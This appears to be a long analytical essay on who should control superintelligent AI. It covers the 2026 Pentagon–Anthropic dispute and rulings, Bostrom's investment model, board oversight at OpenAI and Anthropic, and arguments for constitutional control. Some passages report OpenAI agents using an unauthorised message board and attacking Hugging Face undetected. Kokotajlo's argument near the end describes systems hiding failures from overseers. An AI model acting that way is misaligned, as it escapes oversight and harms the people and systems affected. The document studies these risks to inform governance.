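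When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

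At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had stopped using Claude or begun removing it. Angelo reports that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI reached deals to supply the Pentagon.

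Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, four days after announcing it, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court.

The government continued to need Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and briefed senior officials on it before giving access to anyone outside the company. Amodei met White House officials that month to discuss working together, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

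### What each legal tool allows

| Tool | What it lets the government do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contracting | Choose a different supplier | Leaves the company's other business alone |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Keep a supplier out of the Pentagon's sensitive systems | Requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert them |
| Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Keep a supplier out of an agency's contracts, even as a subcontractor | Covers risks from "any person", but only in federal procurement |
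| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first | Gives the government no ownership |
| Nationalisation | Take ownership or direct command | Needs authority from Congress |

Congress wrote the first of the two supply-chain statutes in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through a globalised technology industry. The Pentagon's instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". The law does not let the secretary ban a company from other agencies, let alone forbid every defence contractor to trade with it, which is what Hegseth's post did.

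The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the President make companies put national defence orders ahead of other customers and allocate scarce materials and services. The government never carried out its threat to use the Act against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on whether the government can use it to remove restrictions from an AI contract. The rules under the Act let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell Claude for the two uses. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same software under a different contract, which would have been a serious argument because the limits on Claude Gov were contractual.

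Nationalisation would go much further than a partnership, and a President could not easily do it alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without Congress's authority. The owners would also be entitled to compensation. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and Congress could hardly vote to spend that much without the public noticing. A classified contract with the company would be far easier to hide, so the public might know less under a partnership, even though it sounds like the milder option.

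These tools work poorly against a company that hides its best model. Exclusion from federal contracts hurts only a company that wants them, and the Defense Production Act is of little use to officials who do not know what to order. A government that wanted to control a secret project would first need a way to find it.

### How two courts reached opposite results

Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. She wrote that the Pentagon could simply stop using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She thought the wider measures looked like punishment. Michael called her decision "a disgrace".

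Her August ruling made the result final in her court. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had punished it without first giving it a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the 2010 statute. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from this claim. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it.

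On 8 April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other statute because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence the majority accepted. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate mid-operation. Since the Supply Chain Security Act covers risks from "any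 person", the majority held that it could apply to Anthropic even if the company was not hostile. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the Act required malicious intent.

Differences in the statutes' wording explain much of the split, but the courts also read the government's motives differently. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism had provoked the punishment. The appeals court attributed it to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin's reading fits the record better. Michael complained in his memo about the company's conduct in the press, and it is hard to see why he would say he was close to a deal with a supplier he thought might sabotage the military. But Anthropic had publicly worried about AI safety for years without being punished, and the government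 acted only when the company refused the term.

The rulings leave the broad ban blocked, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own contracts. By 11 September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

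### What the dispute says about the argument

The government's best point is that "all lawful uses" already has limits, which elected officials set. If Congress thinks the military should never use AI to watch Americans, it can pass a law. Anthropic, a private company, set its own terms and could change them without asking anyone. Michael also said that the company proposed at a December meeting that the Pentagon call it in real time for permission to make an exception, which no commander would want to do during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but complains that the military cannot plan around an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

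Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It knew how Claude failed and did not think the model was reliable enough to make decisions to kill. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use might be lawful even though no legislature had considered it. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported its request for a rehearing. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they fear that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour, and that AI developers would then stop adopting safeguards the Pentagon dislikes.

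The Pentagon did not need to punish Anthropic to keep control of military decisions, because it had other suppliers and the company's refusal was not a veto. This defence of Anthropic would not apply to a company with the only superintelligence. The government would have no other supplier, so the company's refusal to sell would decide what the country could do. The government's claim to control is therefore stronger when it has fewer alternatives.

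The dispute also shows that control over use may not be enough. The appeals court worried that Anthropic's training could limit what Claude would do, even though the company could not interfere with the deployed model. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" AI model. That weakens the case for singling out Anthropic, but it extends the worry to other models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government can control AI on its own terms if it holds the model's weights, because no supplier can then withdraw it. But those weights still contain whatever behaviour the developer trained into them. To be sure how a superintelligence would act, a government would have to supervise its training, as in the kind of project Harris and Harris describe.

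### Whether elected means accountable when the work is secret

Supporters of a government project often cite the Manhattan Project. Harris and Harris note that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar project for AGI. The wartime project was under an elected president, but it is a discouraging example of accountability.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for. President Roosevelt started it with funds he already controlled, and the War Department later put its costs under vague budget headings such as "expediting production". By early 1944 the sums had become too large to hide without help from Congress. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues briefed the Speaker of the House and the chamber's two party leaders. Four senators were briefed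 in June. These seven people, out of 531 members of Congress, got the funding approved without telling the rest what it was for. A few more members of the House learned about the project and toured its Oak Ridge site in May 1945.

The government kept the Manhattan Project secret even from Harry Truman, the next president. In 1943, as a senator leading an investigation into military spending, Truman began to ask about the project's factories. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told him to leave them alone, and he did. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but got no proper briefing until Roosevelt died in April. Voters had re-elected Roosevelt in November 1944 without being able to judge him on the most important weapons programme of the war.

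Stalin knew about the bomb project much earlier. Soviet spies in Britain reported on plans for a bomb in 1941. The next year the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944, gave Soviet intelligence detailed plans of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Kokotajlo's comparison suggests that the secrecy was more effective against Congress than against spies, which is a reason to doubt that state control would solve the security problem Harris and Harris describe.

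The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a partly encouraging precedent. It gave nuclear work to a civilian commission and required the commission to keep a joint committee of 18 legislators "fully and currently informed". Elected officials can therefore oversee classified work, knowing what it is and having the power to refuse to fund it. But Congress passed the act a year after Hiroshima, and the important decisions about superintelligence might all come before anyone has designed the oversight.

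The Manhattan Project is a weak precedent for nationalisation because no private company already had a bomb for the government to take, and because the government didn't run the whole project itself. It owned the plants and the bombs, but DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos.

Secret work could also become a permanent part of AI. Grogan expects a classified national-security track to split off from commercial AI, with different data and rules, and with abilities that the public cannot see or measure. He also claims that freely available models have caught up with the best private ones. That seems to conflict with Mills's description of unreleased models, but Grogan's prediction does not depend on it. Congress had only a small part even in the Anthropic dispute, which was mostly public. The law required Hegseth to notify congressional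 committees. He sent letters, but did not say in them what less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered.

### Whether a takeover would remove the last check

If the government took over the AI companies, the President, who already commands the army and directs federal prosecutors, would also control the companies' most powerful systems. Governments that turn on their own citizens have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of those people refuse. AI could reduce that need, especially through mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the uses that Anthropic rejected. Mass surveillance can find opponents without thousands of informers, and autonomous weapons won't refuse orders on moral grounds unless someone has trained them to. On this view, a company that can refuse the government's demands is one of the few remaining obstacles to a President who wants to abuse AI.

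Supporters of government control reply that courts and elections would remain as checks, and that a company's refusal is a weak one. Anthropic was not accountable to voters, and its refusal denied the Pentagon very little once rival companies had agreed to supply it. A judge appointed under the Constitution did more to restrain the President than the company could have done alone.

But Lin could act only because Anthropic was private and could bring the case. A nationalised company would not sue its owner, and its staff would have less freedom to complain. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the government may restrict its employees' speech in ways that would be unconstitutional for the general public, and secrecy laws would restrict the staff's speech further. The D.C. Circuit's deference also suggests that judges would be least willing to intervene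 in a classified military project during a conflict.

Courts are slow as well. Lin's first order came 27 days after Trump's post, which is quick for a constitutional case. At Agent-4's pace in *AI 2027*, 27 days would allow nearly four years of algorithmic progress. Elections are slower still, and voters in 1944 could not check the Manhattan Project because they had never heard of it.

The objection is therefore strong against a takeover the executive carries out quietly on its own. It is weaker if Congress publicly authorises the takeover and gives legislators from both parties the right to inspect the work and cut off its funding. Luckey's argument, which appeals to legislators as well as the President, supports only the second kind.

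## The case for leaving control with the company

Supporters of private control, like supporters of a government takeover, fear that whoever holds a superintelligence will use it to rule everyone else. They think a company is the safer holder because it has less power of other kinds. A government would add the system to its army, police and prisons, while a company has none of these and depends on suppliers for chips and electricity and on courts to enforce its contracts.

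Companies also have rivals, so a customer who dislikes one company's terms can buy from another, and a researcher who thinks the chief executive has gone too far can join a competitor. People can sue a company that violates their contract or property rights. Suing a government is harder, because governments can often plead immunity or state secrets. A private owner can also refuse a government that would abuse the system. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, though Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, would rather rely on democratic rules than on any company.

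These checks work because a company needs customers, staff and suppliers, but a company with a secret superintelligence might need them much less. Supporters of company control can reply that this is a reason to keep several companies close in capability and strengthen the controls inside each, but a poor reason to give the system to a government, which already has an army.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

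The most developed proposal is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He describes it as "basically the status quo" with improvements, and says he is offering it so that people can compare it with the alternatives, not out of great conviction. The proposal has five elements.

The first is wide shareholding. In his main example, AGI Corp, a publicly traded American company, builds the system. Individuals, investment funds and governments around the world buy its shares. The buyers include governments that America regards as rivals, and any one country could perhaps hold up to 20%. Some shares might carry one vote, others 10 or 1,000. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, and the others might go to founders or to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A rival government that expected a share of the profits would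 have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it.

The second element is a lower risk of *expropriation* (seizure by the state). American leaders would promise not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes, ideally in laws and treaties. The company would borrow methods that oil and mining firms use in unstable countries, such as putting assets in overseas holding companies. It could also spread its data centres across several countries. In one version, the American data centres would keep running only while they received signed messages from enough foreign governments. If the American government seized the company, a large majority of those governments could shut the data centres down by withholding the messages.

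Third, the company would have stronger internal governance than an ordinary large corporation. Its board might meet more often and have its own resources for oversight, and charities with a duty to benefit humanity would ideally own a significant stake. Fourth, the host government would set rules for the company and could block a dangerous product or halt development of more advanced models. The fifth element is whatever international agreements prove feasible, from shared safety standards to arms control.

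Bostrom leaves open whether it would be better for one company or several to develop superintelligence. Each would have less power if there were several, but a single company could stop to fix a problem because no competitor would be close behind. To create a single company, though, the government might have to waive antitrust law and restrict rivals' access to chips, which would remove the competition that makes private control attractive.

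He compares his model with three others that people have proposed for AGI, each based on an existing or historical project.

| Model | Owner | Main drawbacks, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Poorer people and countries have little say |
| Manhattan Project | American government | Excludes about 96% of humanity; risks extreme concentration of power |
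| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Governments jointly | Slow to set up; hard to protect from spies with staff from many countries |
| Intelsat, a treaty organisation for satellites | Governments, with votes roughly in line with investment | Slow to negotiate; needs public money; excludes private investors |

None of the four models would prevent competing projects on its own. Bostrom defends his model mainly as feasible, because it uses existing property and company law, could start immediately, and doesn't require today's AI companies to give up their business. He also argues that it would create a kind of "dual veto", because the company and the government would each have significant power to resist the other.

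### Whether wide ownership would spread control

Bostrom claims his model would also be fairer than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Ownership would be more unequal, at about 0.96, if every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any.

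Bostrom's model would include more people than that national project, but the people at the top would hold more. In the national project, no 1% of the world's people could hold more than about 24% of the total stake. The richest 1% already own almost half of the world's wealth, according to the figures Bostrom cites, and stock ownership is even more concentrated than wealth. Someone who worries mainly about a small group taking over should care more about how much the people at the top hold than about how many people are included.

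Share ownership and voting power can also differ. With Bostrom's illustrative numbers, founders who held one share in a thousand could outvote all the other shareholders if each founder share carried 1,000 votes and every other share carried one. He says ownership and votes should ideally both be widely spread, but his model doesn't guarantee it. Under Anthropic's prospectus, the shares offered to public investors together carry less than half of the general votes.

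The promise not to expropriate is another weak point. The government has to be able to halt the company's work but not to take over the company, and a government that can halt the work can demand almost anything in return for letting it continue. Off switches held by other countries might deter a seizure, but it's hard to imagine an American president letting those countries turn off machines he considered vital to defence.

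Bostrom recognises that ordinary rule-making would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or even a public-private partnership. Moderate supporters of government control want something close to this, so the remaining disagreement is largely about who owns the company and whether the government can take it. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which he expects people may need to rethink governance altogether.

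The model depends on shareholders knowing what they own. Bostrom lists disclosure among the drawbacks of going public, since it could help competitors, and mentions listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda as a way to minimise it. Investors in such a company might be able to vote without knowing that it had a superintelligent system.

### How secrecy could protect people

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) gives a reason for keeping some algorithms and code secret. If every developer has the same ones, the leading developers will be closer together, and none of them will be able to slow down without falling behind.

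Suppose it takes six months to make a finished system safe. A company that is a year ahead can do that work and still be first, but one that is only two months ahead can't. With enough competitors, at least one will probably skip the work. A large lead also helps if safety measures make a system less capable, because the company can accept a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least for a while.

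The paper also has a simple model of who would benefit from secrecy. Suppose a developer needs *k* key ideas and a lone researcher has probability *p* of finding each one in time, and so probability *p*^*k* of finding them all. A team has a higher probability *q* for each idea, so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. If *p* is 10%, a team of ten has a 65% chance of finding each idea. With five ideas needed and nobody publishing, the team is nearly 12,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed. If others have published four of the five, it is only 6.5 times as likely. Secrecy therefore favours large organisations over small groups, which might be more reckless. But this advantage would also help a large company get far ahead of everyone else, and Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic.

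He thinks openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is good on balance, and he accepts that openness in general makes it less likely that a small group will control the future. The argument for secrecy is strongest for code and research methods, which a rival or thief could use directly, and weaker for information about capabilities.

The argument for secrecy provides almost no reason to hide a system from the company's own directors. They aren't going to build a competing one, and telling a handful more people adds little risk when hundreds of researchers already know. A lead over competitors also protects the public only if the company uses it to be careful, and someone has to be able to check that. So the secrecy argument works only if people inside the company know about the system and can stop its leaders.

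### Who can remove whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This duty is a weak constraint by itself, because the directors have wide discretion over the balance and, under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them over it. At both companies, though, another body chooses some or all of the directors.

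A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. It kept control when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The Foundation's stake was about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), but its control comes from a special class of shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the details, and Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments, according to Delaware News (2025).

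The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

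| Body | Power over directors | Power over a model | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoints and removes the company's directors | Acts through its safety committee | Can require access to research, models and staff that it reasonably needs |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | None of its own | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Its chair receives what the company's board regularly receives, plus any safety information shared with that board |
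| California attorney general | None | No direct veto; can go to court over a broken commitment | Regular meetings; 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to changes such as a new mission or owner |
| Anthropic's trust | Elects and removes a majority | Acts through the directors | Depends on a trust agreement that is not public |
| Anthropic's founders | 50.1% of the vote for the remaining directors | Those who are executives direct the work | Whatever they know as insiders |

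On safety and security, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's, because they must ignore shareholders' financial interests and consider only the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission against shareholders' interests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that Anthropic's trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. It would have to ask the directors it elects to dismiss him, and replace them if they refused.

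The trust's majority can also be weaker than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, explains that Anthropic's board had seven seats in early October 2026, before the listing. The trust was entitled to fill four of them, but one of those was empty, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Shareholders had chosen the other three, who included Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the chief executive broke ties. Until the trust filled its empty seat, its directors could not outvote the others.

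The trustees choose their own successors. This protects them from investors, but it also leaves outsiders no obvious way to replace a trust that has become too close to management. In October the trust added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the arrangement. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

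Anthropic argues that this design insulates the company from investors who might put profit before safety. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The design also avoids giving one person control, since each founder has one vote on how to use their special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, Amodei needs three of the other six to agree with him. But this protects the company from its founders only when they disagree.

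### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI's founders worried about one-person control long before they had anything resembling AGI. In 2017 they were discussing a for-profit company, and Elon Musk wanted to run it and hold a majority of the shares. That September, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and co-founder Greg Brockman. He warned that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although Musk had said that his initial control would soon change. Sutskever also told Sam Altman that he and Brockman didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in 2018. The emails became public years later through his lawsuit against OpenAI.

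The founders blocked this plan before it took effect, when nobody yet had the company's money or technology to bargain with. Later directors had a harder task. On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had the legal power to do so, but almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor, which offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

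This is strong evidence that a legal right to remove a chief executive isn't enough if the staff and investors side with him. The outcome is less clear at a company whose agents do most of the research. Employees would have less leverage if they threatened to quit, which could help a board. But practical control of the agents would matter more, and the chief executive would probably have it.

The dispute was also about information. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. ChatGPT is an imperfect example, because OpenAI regarded it as a modest research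 preview built on an existing model. Still, if Toner is right, the directors did not know about a product that the company was about to release publicly, and they would have been less likely to find out about a model that it planned to keep secret.

### Whether the new controls have worked

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring put some of the nonprofit's powers into a written agreement with a state. It also removed the cap on investors' profits, which would have limited their gains if the company became immensely rich. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, considered the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the company's first proposal (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because they supervise charities by law and OpenAI began as one. Anthropic never had a charity at its head, so it has no equivalent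 supervisor.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*). Testimony in Musk's lawsuit now provides some evidence. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that at other times its questions had delayed a model without a formal request. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) finds this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

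*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), offers a useful standard for such claims. The standard requires a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop, already used or tested. Kolter's committee meets much of this standard, since it has a named chair and has used its power at least twice. The trust at Anthropic has used its power to choose directors, but nobody knows whether it would remove them to stop a model.

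The Foundation's independence is more doubtful. Everyone on its board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. OpenAI promised to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Ten months in, it had not named one. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. OpenAI didn't answer when the news outlet CalMatters asked about safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

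### Promises to pause

Companies also make safety promises that no outside body enforces. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

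That is Bostrom's 2016 argument applied to a real company, and it is reasonable. But the public can't tell whether the condition holds when the best models are unreleased. Anthropic might have a six-month lead without knowing it or without disclosing it. A promise that depends on a lead is therefore much harder to check than a promise to stop when a test shows danger. This case also shows how easily a company can change a voluntary rule just as the rule becomes a burden.

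OpenAI has a similar problem with its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe enough. The framework covers internal models and calls for development to stop when a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for that level before any model reached it, but according to Not For Private Gain, it then classed a model called Astra as critical in cybersecurity without having done so. In May 2026, OpenAI also published the weaker Frontier Governance Framework, which mostly covers models released outside the company. This second framework carries more legal risk for OpenAI because breaking it can lead to penalties under California law, but it contains less about secret models.

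Another unusual pledge in OpenAI's charter is that the company will stop competing and help if a careful project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to know how close the other project was, and a secret project would try to hide that.

Companies held models back in 2026 even when it cost them money. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations instead of putting it on general sale. In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing as Astra approached the critical level, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It announced new safeguards and a revision of its Preparedness Framework, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. These decisions show that companies do not always follow commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence that a company would give up using a powerful model itself, because Anthropic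 still had Mythos while most customers did not, and OpenAI's pause was short.

The industry's leaders say they can't do much more alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September Amodei called for the industry to slow its progress and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Altman made the same promise. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company only to the evaluators, with any slowdown depending on the rest of the industry. If one company slowed down alone, it might achieve little, but that is no reason a company couldn't give its own board better information.

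### If leaders hid the system from the board

Suppose the chief executive of OpenAI and a small team trained a superintelligence and told the directors it was an ordinary research model. Kolter could attend all the company's board meetings and read everything the directors received, but he would not learn about the superintelligence, because the information he is guaranteed depends on what management tells the directors. The Foundation's board would be no better informed, since it has almost the same members. The attorney general could ask questions at the regular meetings, but building a superintelligence is not one of the events that require 21 days' notice.

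The Foundation's best tool would be its right of access to OpenAI's research, models and staff. If the two disagree about what access the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could send experts to look for undisclosed models without waiting for a warning, but it apparently doesn't have the technical staff to do this. Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, may have a better view of the work than the Foundation, because under the 2025 deal it kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

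The safety committee's power to halt a release would not help, because OpenAI's leaders would have no release planned. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, but it can demand other safeguards only if it knows about the project.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the president both sit on the board, so oversight by the directors whom the trust elected depends on what those two tell them. Two of the trust's directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up a safety and risk committee. If the trust's directors suspected that they were being misled, the board could investigate or dismiss the chief executive, provided that the trust had filled its majority of the seats and those directors voted together. If they suspected nothing, the trust's power to replace them would not help, because the new directors would know no more than the old ones.

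Leaders might also fail to tell the board because they don't understand what is happening themselves. From 12 May 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board. Staff noticed some of this activity that month but missed its significance. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. Nobody outside the company knows what the safety committee had heard before then. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation.

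Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a remedy that a company could adopt without waiting for its rivals or a new law. Before any consequential decision about a model, someone would record who was making it, who objected and whether it could still be reversed. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The company could keep the technical content secret, but not the existence of the record. This would fit the legitimate argument for secrecy, which covers methods but not decisions. Leaders determined to deceive the board could still leave the record blank, but they would need everyone who worked on the system to go along with it. Embedded evaluators with the access that Amodei and Altman promised might notice the gap and could warn the board or the public, though they currently have no power to order anyone to stop.

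## The case for dividing control under a constitution

A chief executive or a President with sole control of a superintelligence would be dangerous because nobody could make them stop. Supporters of *constitutional control* reject both options. They would divide control among the legislature, the executive and the courts under public law, so that no person or body could decide alone how to build, use or change the system. The company might still own it and the military might still use it, but each would need the consent of people it had not chosen.

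### Why the choice between company and President is a false one

Days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that the public should rely on neither side. Schneier, a computer security expert, and Sanders accepted that a weapons buyer can reasonably want products without a supplier's conditions, and that a company can reasonably refuse to sell. But they saw the stand taken by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as mostly posturing. The leading models were so similar that users preferred the best one to the tenth best only about six times in ten, and a reputation for ethics could therefore be worth more to Anthropic than the lost contract.

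If people find AI surveillance or autonomous weapons unacceptable, Sanders and Schneier want a law against those military activities, along with stronger legal protections in government procurement. A company's refusal is a poor substitute for law because another supplier can step in, as OpenAI did within hours. They say little about what the new laws should contain. They also describe a market of nearly equal AI systems, which would not fit a hidden system that far outperformed the rest, but such a system would strengthen the case for law.

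Palmer Luckey objects that a supplier who sets conditions for the military takes decisions away from elected leaders. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replies that democracy requires the public to choose its leaders and those leaders to decide on national security, but does not require private people to supply their work for any purpose, on the government's terms, under threat of ruin. Wiblin also rejects the charge that people who want public oversight of AI must welcome whatever the government does to an AI company. For example, someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets and still object when he closes them to collect bribes.

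Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might want limits on AI that would also bind a less scrupulous successor. He cites a poll by YouGov and The Economist in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their tools as to oppose it. This public support is a good reason for Congress to pass such restrictions, but a weak reason to leave them to companies, which can drop them. He argues mainly for a company's right to withhold a product. That right would not cover using a superintelligence to increase the company's own power, which goes far beyond withholding it.

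### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo explains what could go wrong if a small group from the company and the White House secretly shared control.

1. A company may well train AGI before 2030. Its leaders will probably keep the system secret for months while they use it to build more powerful ones.
2. Because of the secrecy, only a few dozen people will work on whether the system is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and selected officials will decide which of their warnings to act on.
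3. Hurried, largely automated development will produce at least a few failures that the system itself tries to hide. Once the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, a single failure of this kind can be catastrophic.
4. The group will therefore most likely end up with a superhuman system that has the wrong goals, while believing that it has the right ones.
5. If the system does have the goals they intended, the same few people will have unprecedented power. They could order it to help them take over the American government, and later the world.

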